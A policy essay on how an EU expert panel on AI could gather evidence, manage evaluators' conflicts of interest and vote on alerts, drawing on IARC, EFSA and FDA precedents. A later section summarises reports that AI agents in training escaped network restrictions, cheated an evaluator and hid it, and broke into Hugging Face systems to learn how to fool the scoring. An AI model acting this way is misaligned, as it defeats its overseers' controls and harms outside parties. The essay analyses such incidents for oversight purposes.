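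The AI Act Advisory Forum advises the Commission and has no part in qualified alerts. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the AI Office suggested possible topics, and members discussed AI companions and AI agents in small groups. The panel's chair and vice-chair came to explain their work and explore how the bodies could help one another. A meeting like this is useful for general questions, such as how companies use agents, but its size makes it a poor place to find out why one model's monitoring failed.

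The panel can draw on industry expertise through thematic hearings. Article 7(5) of the regulation that governs it lets the panel hear stakeholders to gather evidence for its tasks, including qualified alerts. At least three of the 60 members have to ask for a hearing, and the chair "may" then ask the secretariat to organise one. The low threshold helps members who suspect something that their colleagues don't, but the word "may" seems to let the chair refuse.

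The European Commission must publish the participants and conclusions of a hearing. That makes quiet lobbying harder, but if a hearing were about whether one company's agent can escape its controls, customers and investors would learn of the panel's suspicions long before 31 members had agreed to any alert. The panel could avoid this by holding hearings on a type of failure and inviting several providers. It could ask all of them how they detect an agent that tries to copy itself, for example, and leave questions about one model to a formal request for documents.

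Hearings are also limited because only the rapporteur and the (normally two) contributors to a task can see confidential documents that the AI Office has obtained from a provider. A specialist at a hearing could therefore explain how such monitoring usually works, but couldn't say whether the provider's own logs looked normal. This restriction also makes industry ties matter far more among those three people than among the other 57 members.

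### Panel members who work for evaluators

Some members of the EU panel lead organisations that test models or promote testing. Marius Hobbhahn is chief executive of Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive their developers. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models' safeguards. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, heads AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

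The field is small, so overlaps are hard to avoid. According to the University of Cambridge, five of the 60 members, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of one of its research centres. The AI Office also draws on this field. The Commission has hired METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI to help it watch for loss of control, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*. METR, an American non-profit that tests models for catastrophic risks, has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon.

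Evaluators know more about the leading models than almost anyone outside the companies, but they need the companies' cooperation to get that knowledge. Hobbhahn's case shows the difficulty. In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. The EU panel had recently contributed questions for OpenAI about models that escaped control. The agreement is between Apollo and OpenAI, so Article 10's ban on an expert's own contracts may not cover it. But an alert about an OpenAI model could affect whether OpenAI invites Apollo back.

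This doesn't show that Hobbhahn is biased, or which way a bias would run. An evaluator might go easy on a company to keep its access, or exaggerate dangers because finding them is its business. The panel should treat the head of an evaluator as a specialist whenever it considers a company that the evaluator works with. Hobbhahn could then explain how Apollo tests for deception, while other members draft the alert and vote on it.

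Confidentiality creates a separate problem. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what OpenAI's employees tell its staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. A panel member bound by such terms could know that a key assumption in a debate was false, yet be unable to say so. The panel should therefore ask its members about confidentiality obligations as well as financial interests.

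### The argument over embedded evaluators

The wider dispute about evaluators' independence intensified in the autumn of 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September, set out what would make such arrangements credible. More than a hundred people signed it in a personal capacity, including Brundage, Gleave and at least two other members of the EU panel.

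The letter says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators they let in, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Companies should embed several evaluators and let them disagree in public. Evaluators should be free to publish, apart from limited redactions, and companies should not retaliate against them for unwelcome results. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees.

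OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, meets some of these conditions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce, a non-profit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides which requests for further access to grant, and can ask Transluce to redact anything that isn't public. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

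Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", the phrase OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to its employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

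Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) had already warned in January that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. A favourable report from an embedded evaluator may therefore mean only that the evaluator couldn't look in the right place. Transluce promises to report which requests OpenAI refused, and a panel should read that list before it reads the findings. Transluce will also give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the panel could ask the AI Office to request that version.

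Other critics worried more about funding than about access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a blog post of 28 November, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the funding and staff of the Forum's twelve member organisations. He found that billionaires with investments in AI companies also fund charities, that those charities fund many of the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked how people would feel if investors in oil companies had funded the groups that inspect those companies. He applied the test in METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less.

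People involved in the Forum replied to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1, its 19-page standard for independent evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 3 December 2026) argues that the standard has large gaps. AEF-1 covers whether an evaluator's staff work for the provider or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not whether they recently left one or are discussing a job there. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about the previous four years.

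In one of his examples, METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment in its assessment of Anthropic, although one of its evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed those talks itself, but a less open organization could have given the same answer and kept the talks secret without breaking that part of the standard.

Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, or even that it still holds the shares. But this kind of tie to a rival got the decision on Hopveus overturned. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, so Goodfire may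 have had reasons to be biased for or against OpenAI.

The criticism shows that evaluators have ties but doesn't show that those ties have changed any result, and Bak-Coleman says his point is partly about appearances. Excluding everyone with ties would also disqualify most of the people who know how to do the work. But he is right that the Forum wrote its own standard with little regard for the rules medicine has used for decades. One of those rules would suit AI panels well. On guideline panels of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, a member with a tie to a company or its competitor may discuss recommendations affected by that tie but may not vote on them.

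The AI Office has begun to write its own rules. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It published a report on the workshop in October. Participants liked the proposal overall but asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The European Commission says that evaluators should be free from "the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence". If the final scores measure only that, they would not cover investors, rivals or job offers, which are the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. The Office chose the participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some of them were probably commenting on rules that would apply to them.

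Scores alone can't remove the main pressure on evaluators, which is that a provider chooses who evaluates its models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators. If this body also assigned evaluators to providers, they could publish unwelcome results without risking their next job. The body would need protection from its funders, but checking one institution would be easier than checking dozens of private agreements.

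### Roles for an AI panel

An AI panel could combine IARC's roles with the cardiologists' rule. The EU regulation doesn't provide for invited specialists, but the panel could use hearings for much the same purpose and set out how they work in its rules of procedure.

The provider under review should be able to correct factual errors before an alert goes out, because one wrong number could discredit the rest of the alert. It should see only the factual passages, because if it saw the conclusion, it could lobby panel members before the vote. It should also have a short deadline and know that the panel will publish its comments, apart from trade secrets.

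| Participant | May supply facts | May comment on drafts | May attend discussions | May vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel member with no relevant tie | Yes | Yes, and may write them | Yes | Yes |
| Panel member whose employer works with the provider or a rival | Yes, after stating the tie | In writing, on technical points | Until the panel turns to its conclusion | No |
| Outside specialist, such as an evaluator or former employee | Yes | Only on passages the rapporteur sends | When invited | No |
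| Provider under review | Yes, in writing or at a hearing | Only on factual errors and trade secrets | Hearings only | No |
| Rival provider | Yes, on general methods | No | Hearings on general topics | No |
| Advisory Forum | Yes, on how people use AI | No | Hearings on general topics | No |
| AI Office staff in the secretariat | Yes | Only on legal and formal points | Yes | No |

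## Getting and weighing the evidence

A well-chosen panel still has to decide which evidence to accept and how much to trust it. IARC and EFSA made those decisions differently when they assessed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, and they reached opposite verdicts within eight months.

### Two verdicts on one weedkiller

In March 2015, IARC's working group put glyphosate in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans" (IARC, 2015). It found "limited" evidence of cancer in people, mainly from studies linking glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. It also relied on "sufficient" evidence of cancer in laboratory animals and "strong" evidence that glyphosate damages DNA.

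In November 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to people. Germany had drafted the assessment, and experts from other EU member states reviewed it with EFSA's scientists. EFSA (2015) reported that all but one of the national experts agreed that neither the human nor the animal evidence showed that glyphosate causes cancer.

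The difference between hazard and risk explained much of the split over aspartame, but it can't explain this split, because EFSA's conclusion was about hazard too.

The EU reassessed glyphosate when its approval came up for renewal. This time the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) assessed the hazard and EFSA assessed the risk, as Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR, explains. In 2022 ECHA decided that glyphosate did not meet the criteria for a carcinogen. In July 2023 EFSA's *Glyphosate* reported that the review had found gaps in the data but no "critical areas of concern".

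The word "critical" is easy to misread because a concern counts as critical only if it affects every proposed use, according to the notice as reproduced by Certifico. *Report paves way for EU to renew glyphosate use* (2023) noted that EFSA had found a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of glyphosate's 23 proposed uses, but this risk did not count as critical. The European Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years in November 2023.

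### Pure substance or finished product

Farmers spray products that mix glyphosate with other chemicals, such as some that help it enter the plant. EFSA assessed only pure glyphosate, because EU law leaves national authorities to assess each product, while IARC assessed both pure glyphosate and the products. EFSA wrote that this "mainly explains" the different results. Some products damaged DNA in tests where pure glyphosate did not, which suggested that the other ingredients were responsible.

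IARC rejected this explanation and said that the evidence of DNA damage was strong for pure glyphosate as well. EFSA's account also can't explain the disagreement over the animal evidence, since IARC based its "sufficient" rating on studies of pure glyphosate. Participants in a later workshop, reported in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely*, thought the split came more from how each side had read the animal studies than from the products or the different mandates.

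### Published studies or company reports

IARC accepts only evidence that outsiders can read and check. Pesticide makers have to test their products on animals, but they own the reports and have usually kept them confidential. IARC therefore saw most of these studies as summaries published by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and an international committee. IARC left out some newer company studies because the tables available online gave too little detail for an independent assessment.

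The EU's assessors had the full reports. They considered five mouse studies, compared with IARC's two, and nine long-term rat studies. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, by scientists who had worked on the EU assessment, lists this larger dataset among the main reasons for the different verdicts. IARC's defenders answered that nobody outside the process could check conclusions drawn from confidential reports.

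EFSA's conclusion depended on judgement as well as on the extra studies. In three of the five mouse studies, malignant lymphomas became more common in males as the dose rose. EFSA dismissed one of the three because a virus had infected the mice, and another because the number of tumours was within that laboratory's usual range. Those judgements may be sound, but in 2015 an outsider had no way to examine the reports behind them.

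EFSA also had a fair complaint about IARC. In November 2015 Christopher Portier, IARC's invited specialist, and 95 other scientists wrote to the Commission to criticise the EU assessment. EFSA pointed out in *Specific responses to the open letter sent by Prof. Christopher Portier* that detailed German summaries of the newer studies had been public since April 2014 and that IARC had not used them. Yet IARC had been willing to rely on other regulators' summaries of the older studies.

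### How to count tumours

The two bodies also used different statistical tests, and the choice of test can reverse a result. Suppose a laboratory gives four groups of 50 mice no glyphosate, a low dose, a medium dose and a high dose. The groups develop 0, 0, 1 and 3 kidney tumours, in that order.

A pairwise test compares one dosed group with the untreated mice. All three tumours in the high-dose and untreated groups were in high-dose mice, which would happen by chance about 12% of the time. A trend test checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across all four groups. If the four tumours fell at random among the 200 mice, a trend at least this strong towards the higher doses would appear about 2% of the time. Scientists usually take anything under 5% as a sign that chance is not the explanation, so the same mice give a positive result on the trend test and a negative result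 on the pairwise test.

IARC relied on a significant trend in rare kidney tumours in one mouse study and in blood vessel tumours in another, although no single dosed group differed significantly from the untreated mice. EFSA objected that the scientists who designed the studies had planned pairwise comparisons, and that anyone who changes the method afterwards needs a good reason. That principle is sound, because an analyst who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on data with no real effect has a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

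Under the EPA's own cancer guidelines, however, a significant result on either test is enough to reject chance as the explanation. The workshop participants pointed out that requiring both makes assessors more likely to miss a real carcinogen. So the choice of test trades false alarms against misses, as the choice of how to count borderline growths did in the dioxin studies.

EFSA also discounted the tumours because they didn't appear consistently from one study to the next, and some appeared only at very high doses. In a 1983 study the top dose was 4,841 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, almost 10,000 times the 0.5 mg that EFSA considers acceptable for people. Doses that make an animal ill can cause tumours indirectly, by killing cells that the body then has to replace. IARC replied that tumours had appeared without such illness, and that very rare tumours may appear only at high doses.

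According to The Ecologist's *IARC*, the EPA classified glyphosate as possibly carcinogenic in 1985 because of tumours in mice, then re-evaluated the same mouse study and in 1991 declared evidence of non-carcinogenicity.

It seems that IARC was right to take the trends seriously and that EFSA was right to ask why they didn't recur. New evidence may matter more than reanalysing the old mouse studies. In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute, an Italian cancer research centre, reported tumours in rats at doses as low as the EU's acceptable daily intake. If its finding holds up, the argument about excessive doses will be much weaker. The Commission asked ECHA and EFSA to evaluate the study in June 2025, and both agencies met the Institute that December.

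### What Aaron Blair knew

The largest study of people was the Agricultural Health Study, which follows more than 50,000 American farmers and other pesticide users. In its early results, 71 of 41,035 glyphosate users had developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma, compared with 21 of 13,280 non-users. The disease was therefore about 1.1 times as common among users, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier analysis compared 650 patients with 1,933 people who didn't have the disease. In its raw figures, the odds of the disease were about 1.8 times as high for people who had used glyphosate.

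IARC did not let the large study outweigh the others, because the study's participants had not been followed long enough for many cancers to appear. Data from a longer follow-up would clearly have helped, and the chair of the working group knew that such data existed.

The chair was Aaron Blair, a retired epidemiologist from the US National Cancer Institute. *Carcinogenicity of tetrachlorvinphos, parathion, malathion, diazinon, and glyphosate* (2015) lists him first among the members. He had also worked on the Agricultural Health Study and co-wrote *Glyphosate Results Revisited* (De Roos, Svec and colleagues, 2005), which defended the study's early findings. In June 2017 the Reuters journalist Kate Kelland reported Blair's testimony in a lawsuit against Monsanto. He had known before the IARC meeting about newer, unpublished results that showed no link with the disease. He agreed that they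 would have lowered the combined estimate of risk and made glyphosate less likely to meet IARC's criteria.

Critics of IARC concluded from this that the working group had reached its verdict without the most important human evidence, and that its chair had kept quiet about that evidence. Campaigns against the agency often cited the episode. IARC responded that its rules exclude unpublished results, no matter who offers them. Other members couldn't have checked a draft that no journal had reviewed, and if a chair may bring in private findings, a company's scientists could ask to do the same.

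The study's team published its update in November 2017, covering 54,251 people, and found no significant association with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. In 2019 Luoping Zhang and colleagues combined that update with other studies and still estimated that the most heavily exposed people had a 41% higher risk. So the missing data would have weakened the human evidence but probably wouldn't have ended the argument.

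They might not have changed the classification either. Under IARC's current criteria, the evidence from mice and on mechanism could have been enough for Group 2A without studies of people.

The episode can be explained without bad faith. But under its rule, IARC treated evidence that existed but couldn't yet be checked as if there were none. The group could have recorded that an update was coming and promised to look again when it came out.

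### Benbrook's count and a retracted review

Charles Benbrook, an American agricultural economist, tried to measure how much the choice of studies mattered. In *How Did the US EPA and IARC Reach Diametrically Opposed Conclusions on the Genotoxicity of Glyphosate-Based Herbicides?* (2019), he compared the tests for DNA damage that the EPA and IARC had listed. The EPA had relied mostly on unpublished tests commissioned by companies, and 99% of those were negative. IARC had relied mostly on published studies, and 70% of those tests (83 of 118) were positive. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*, a later commentary that Benbrook co-wrote, makes the same complaint about EU regulators.

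The difference is striking, but it can't be taken as a measure of company influence. Benbrook counted every test equally, and many of the company tests repeated a few standard methods on pure glyphosate, so one real negative could be counted many times. The published studies used a wider range of methods and often tested finished products. Some injected animals with nearly lethal doses, at which dying cells can be mistaken for DNA damage. Journals are also more likely to publish positive findings. Benbrook declared that he had been a paid expert witness for people suing Monsanto. It would be fairer to compare tests that used the same method on the same substance and see whether the results depend on who paid.

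The clearest evidence of hidden company influence concerns a 2000 review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, in which Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro concluded that glyphosate posed no health risk to people. It became one of the most cited papers on the subject. Monsanto emails released in court in 2017 suggested that company employees had written parts of it. The journal retracted the review in late 2025, after Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes asked it to. Its editor cited the apparent ghostwriting, the possibility that Monsanto had paid the authors, and the fact that the conclusions about cancer rested only on Monsanto's unpublished studies. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, said the paper had acknowledged Monsanto's role.

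When the emails first appeared, EFSA said its assessment would stand because the EU's experts had read the original studies, not just the review. This is a good defence and the strongest practical argument for demanding raw data, since anyone who had relied on the review lost their evidence when the journal retracted it. The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer, because it doesn't change the quality of the underlying studies.

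### What the EU changed

In 2017 more than a million people signed a European petition to ban glyphosate and make regulators use only published studies that public authorities had commissioned. In March 2019 the EU's General Court ruled that the European Food Safety Authority had been wrong to withhold parts of the company studies on glyphosate. A few months later the EU adopted Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since 27 March 2021.

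The regulation makes it much harder for companies to hide bad results. When a company commissions a study to support an application, it must tell EFSA the title, purpose, laboratory and dates, and the laboratory must report the study too. A company that submits a study it didn't report, or leaves out one it did, must give a good reason or face a delay of about six months.

EFSA also has to publish the studies as soon as it accepts an application as valid, so that outside scientists can comment during the assessment. Companies can keep some commercial details secret. In a serious controversy, the Commission can order new studies to check the old ones.

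Companies still choose and pay the laboratories, which is what the petitioners most wanted to change. Publishing evidence also doesn't guarantee that anyone can digest it. The EU assessment report behind the 2023 review of glyphosate was about 11,000 pages long.

### The same rules for model tests

A provider can repeat a safety test far more cheaply than a pesticide maker can repeat a two-year rat study. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time and the runs are independent. A provider that runs it three times has a 27% chance of getting at least one clean result, and one that runs it ten times has a 65% chance. The provider could then publish only a clean result, and readers couldn't tell whether other runs had flagged the model.

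An equivalent of the 2019 regulation would need a register, which the AI Office could keep. Before running a test it meant to rely on in dealings with the Office, a provider would enter the exact model version, the question, the method and the result that would count as dangerous. It would also have to state how hard the testers would try, including their tools, time and number of attempts, because a half-hearted test can make any model look safe. An outside evaluator would file its own entry, as laboratories do. The provider would then report every run and, when it released the model, publish the results except for details that could help an attacker.

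Providers could reasonably object that they test models constantly and can't register everything, so the duty to register should cover only tests that support a claim of safety. A test that reveals a danger by accident should count as evidence even if no one registered it.

AI would also need a rule that food safety doesn't. Providers should keep every tested version of a model working for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and let approved evaluators run it. Secure storage would cost providers money, and old models would remain worth stealing, but without this rule nobody could check most test results, because a test can't be repeated once the provider has retired or altered the model.

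### How the EU panel gets a provider's data

The EU panel can't itself demand anything from a provider, but it can ask the AI Office to have the Commission do so. Articles 15 to 17 of the panel's regulation set out the procedure. The table traces an alert that a few members have started on their own initiative.

| Step | What the rules require | Where the alert could get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Rapporteur | Only a member appointed as rapporteur can make the request | The Commission "may" appoint one, with no deadline |
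| Consent | At least a third of members, or 20 of 60, must authorise it | The members must persuade colleagues before they have the evidence |
| Necessity | The request must show that the task can't be done without the data, and ask for no more than it needs | It is hard to specify documents that nobody on the panel has seen |
| Decision | The AI Office has two weeks | The clock stops whenever the Office asks for more information |
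| Access | Only the rapporteur and two contributors can read the data, for a limited time | An alert needs 31 votes, and at most three of the voters will have read the evidence |

The first step is the weakest. The European Commission lets members begin preparing an alert whenever they like, but a member who isn't a rapporteur has no right to ask for data. The text is also unclear about who appoints rapporteurs. Under Article 7, the Commission does so in consultation with the chair, but Article 15 refers to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat, so three concerned members could spend weeks finding out whom to ask.

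The necessity test could also work against the panel. Because the panel needs only a "reason to suspect" a danger, a cautious official could answer that the panel already has enough evidence to act and doesn't need the provider's documents. Lowering the threshold for an alert therefore makes it harder to prove that the data are necessary.

Even after a request succeeds, the rapporteur has to describe how the panel will keep the material safe, and the AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a security risk. That is reasonable for files that might help someone steal or misuse a model, but it gives the Office a second opportunity to withhold material from the panel.

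Some requests may fall outside the rules. OpenAI attributed much of the Hugging Face break-in to a research prototype it had never released, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover such a model.

The Commission could remove the worst obstacle by promising to appoint a rapporteur within a week whenever three members ask, the same number that can call for a hearing. The AI Office could also agree to treat data as necessary if they might confirm or dispel a suspicion. If neither happens, the panel can still send the alert on the evidence it has and list the documents that would resolve the suspicion, which the Office can request itself. For an alert that only opens an inquiry, this may often be faster than using Article 15.

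### The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no power to ask for data, so its brief of 21 September 2026, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, shows what a panel can do with what others choose to release. The brief covers events between May and July, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and communicated across runs that were supposed to be separate. The agents also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. The panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation and wider research.

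These sources differ a good deal in quality. In its 37-page report, OpenAI admitted that it had missed early warning signs. But the report left out the instructions that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's account was shorter and contained more hard evidence from its own systems. As the victim, Hugging Face also had an interest in the story, but it had no reason to protect OpenAI.

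METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the independent investigation at OpenAI's request. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and spoke to staff. They also say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

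In July, METR said investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months, much longer than the six days of the August investigation. Critics of that investigation objected that the investigators could not run the model behind most of the activity and had used AI to analyse the transcripts.

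Even with limited access, the investigators corrected early reports about why the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Those reports said the agents wanted to steal the answers to a test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce answers, and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. A panel that had published in July would have got the reason wrong.

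The brief's main conclusion was that three conditions had occurred together outside a laboratory: an unintended goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed this. The panel accepted that the immediate lesson was about neglected security, but was more worried that training can lead agents to conceal their actions. It separated what the incident showed from what might happen later, which is good practice for any panel.

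The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It describes approaches from fields such as aviation and nuclear power instead of making recommendations. It also leaves open whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can understand them and plan around them.

The brief is weakest in explaining why the agents acted as they did. Tucker and colleagues objected in October that it treats the agents' written reasoning as if it revealed a mind at work. They argue that such text reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context. The brief says that words such as "goal" and "try" are shorthand for behaviour, but it also suggests that some agents "willingly" gave up a reward to help the group.

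Reasoning that regularly comes before a certain action helps to predict that action, whatever it reveals about motives, so the critics go too far if they mean that the text is useless. They are right that it is weaker evidence than a server log. The logs show what the agents did, but to find out why, investigators would have to rerun the same models under different conditions and see what changed. They had no chance to do that with the main model.

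### Relying on developers' own tests

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had already made a broader criticism of the UN panel's evidence in July, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They pointed out that the panel had warned about developers assessing their own systems, but had then based its claims about AI's abilities largely on evidence from developers and people close to them, such as benchmark scores and forecasts of how quickly agents are taking on longer tasks. They wanted the panel to say how it corrects for the source of this evidence, not to discard it.

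The panel should meet this modest request. The September brief partly met it, because it could compare OpenAI's report with the victim's account and an outside investigation. But OpenAI had invited the investigators and decided what they could see, so even the independent evidence came partly through the company.

Refusing all company evidence would be worse. IARC's rule kept out studies that nobody could check, but also some that mattered. An AI panel with the same rule could say almost nothing about unreleased models or internal incidents. EFSA used all the evidence, but for years could not show how it reached its conclusions. A panel can avoid both problems if it accepts evidence from any source and tells readers what kind each piece is.

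### Grading the evidence

The panel could give each important piece of evidence separate grades for its source, how much the panel could see, and whether anyone else has reproduced it.

| Grade | Origin | Access | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | People with no tie to the provider designed, paid for and ran the work | The panel can examine the raw records and run the model | Someone independent has repeated it |
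| B | Outsiders did the work, but the provider invited them, paid them or set the limits | The panel has a full report, or a selection of the records | Someone independent could repeat it, but nobody has |
| C | The provider did the work itself | The panel has only a summary | Nobody can repeat it, because the model or the data are unavailable |

The METR and Redwood investigation would get B for both origin and access, but C for repeatability unless OpenAI let others run the models. OpenAI's own report would get C for all three. The company studies of glyphosate would have got C for origin in 2015, but the EU's assessors could see the full reports, and any competent laboratory could have repeated the experiments.

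The panel should publish the three grades separately, because an average would hide the difference between an honest summary that nobody can check and a company's test that two rivals have confirmed. The grades do not measure the quality of the method, which the members still have to judge.

Weak evidence can be enough for an inquiry alert, but an urgent alert should rest on at least one finding that someone outside the provider has repeated or taken directly from raw records. The panel should be equally strict about evidence that a model is safe, and should never close an alert based only on a provider's summary of a test its model passed. A provider's admission that something went wrong deserves more trust than its reassurance, because it has less reason to invent a problem.

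The Blair episode suggests that a member who knows of relevant unpublished results should have to tell the panel they exist, even if confidentiality prevents the member from saying more. The panel would then ask for the data and set a deadline, after which it would decide without them and list them in the alert as evidence it could not examine. If a provider refuses access, the alert should also record the refusal and the provider's reason.

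## Deliberating, voting and recording dissent

Sixty experts can read the same evidence and still disagree about whether to send an alert. The panel's voting rule determines whether it sends one, and its rule on dissent determines how much of the disagreement outsiders see.

### Consensus, majority and the simultaneous vote

IARC's working groups look for consensus, which the agency defines as broad but not necessarily unanimous agreement. If the chair can't tell whether a group has reached consensus, they may poll the members, and a majority can then decide. In October 2015, for example, a majority of a 22-member group concluded that there was sufficient evidence that processed meat causes cancer in people. IARC's summary used the word "majority" but gave no count or names. When members read the evidence very differently, the group is supposed to summarise the alternatives and indicate how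 much support each has.

EFSA's founding law, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), requires its panels to decide by a majority of their members and to record minority opinions. A minority opinion is a signed statement by members who disagree with the panel's conclusion, and it is published with that conclusion. EFSA's *Decision of the Management Board of the European Food Safety Authority* (2019), which applied from January 2020 until EFSA replaced it, required at least two-thirds of a panel to attend and each member present to vote for or against. Dissenters had to present their objections at or before the meeting that would adopt the opinion, support them with arguments, and identify the part of the text they disputed. The panel then had to discuss the objections. Any other views that members expressed during the deliberations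 stayed confidential.

Members of the American medicines committees used to vote one at a time, going around the table. Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007) reported that the FDA wanted them to vote simultaneously so that they would not influence one another, and that the agency suggested a show of hands, "yes" and "no" cards or written ballots. Members now vote on electronic devices, and once everyone has voted, each member states their vote aloud and explains it.

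The FDA decided against secret ballots so that each expert's opinion would be "clearly understood and identified with that expert". *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) also connects open voting with the suspicion that experts collude with drug companies.

| Body | What a decision needs | How members vote | What outsiders learn about dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
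| IARC working group | Broad agreement, or a majority if that fails | The chair may poll them | The competing interpretations, usually without names |
| EFSA panel | A majority of all members | For or against | Signed minority opinions |
| US medicines committee | Nothing fixed, since the FDA decides | All at once, then each explains | Every member's vote and reasons |
| EU panel, for a qualified alert | A majority of all members | Its rules of procedure must settle this | The regulation doesn't mention minority opinions |

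The European Commission requires the EU panel to adopt and publish rules of procedure. The Commission's page about the panel did not include any when it was last updated on 5 November 2026, so the panel may still have time to choose among these methods.

### Do experts copy one another's votes?

At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the chair of an FDA committee asked a Dr Katona to begin the voting. "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question," Katona replied. Only the first member votes without hearing how anyone else voted, and by the end a member may have heard a dozen colleagues agree. Economists call it herding when people set aside their own reading of the evidence because of what others have already chosen.

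Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used a change in the FDA's voting method to measure herding. They collected 10,466 yes-or-no votes from transcripts of committee meetings between 1996 and 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48% of the 375 questions they voted on one by one and 29% of the 438 they voted on simultaneously.

That gap doesn't prove that anyone herded, because the later questions may have been harder. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model in which each member has a private view of the drug and some members also take earlier votes into account. They used the exact order of the votes to estimate how many did so. About half were willing to be influenced, but earlier votes usually matched a member's own view and so didn't change their vote. Only about 9% of votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning the member would otherwise have voted the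 other way. The committees averaged about 13 votes per question, so this is roughly one herd vote per question.

Swaying one vote in 13 seldom changes the result, but it makes a committee look more certain than it is. In simulations where a drug was equally likely to be good or bad, voting in turn raised the share of unanimous results from 9% to 25%. Temporary members were more open to influence than regular ones (55% compared with 38%), and voting in turn did the most damage when the evidence was imprecise. Both conditions apply to the EU panel. Its members first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission, and the tests they rely on are still new.

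Another study links the same reform to better discussion before the vote. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examined transcripts from 563 FDA meetings between 1999 and 2016 and found a similar fall in unanimity, from about 45% of questions to 26%. Once members knew they would have to vote without hearing their colleagues' verdicts, they asked one another more questions, shared speaking time more equally and covered a wider range of topics. Most of the fall in unanimity went along with these changes. When the researchers controlled for the breadth of discussion, the direct effect of the voting method shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

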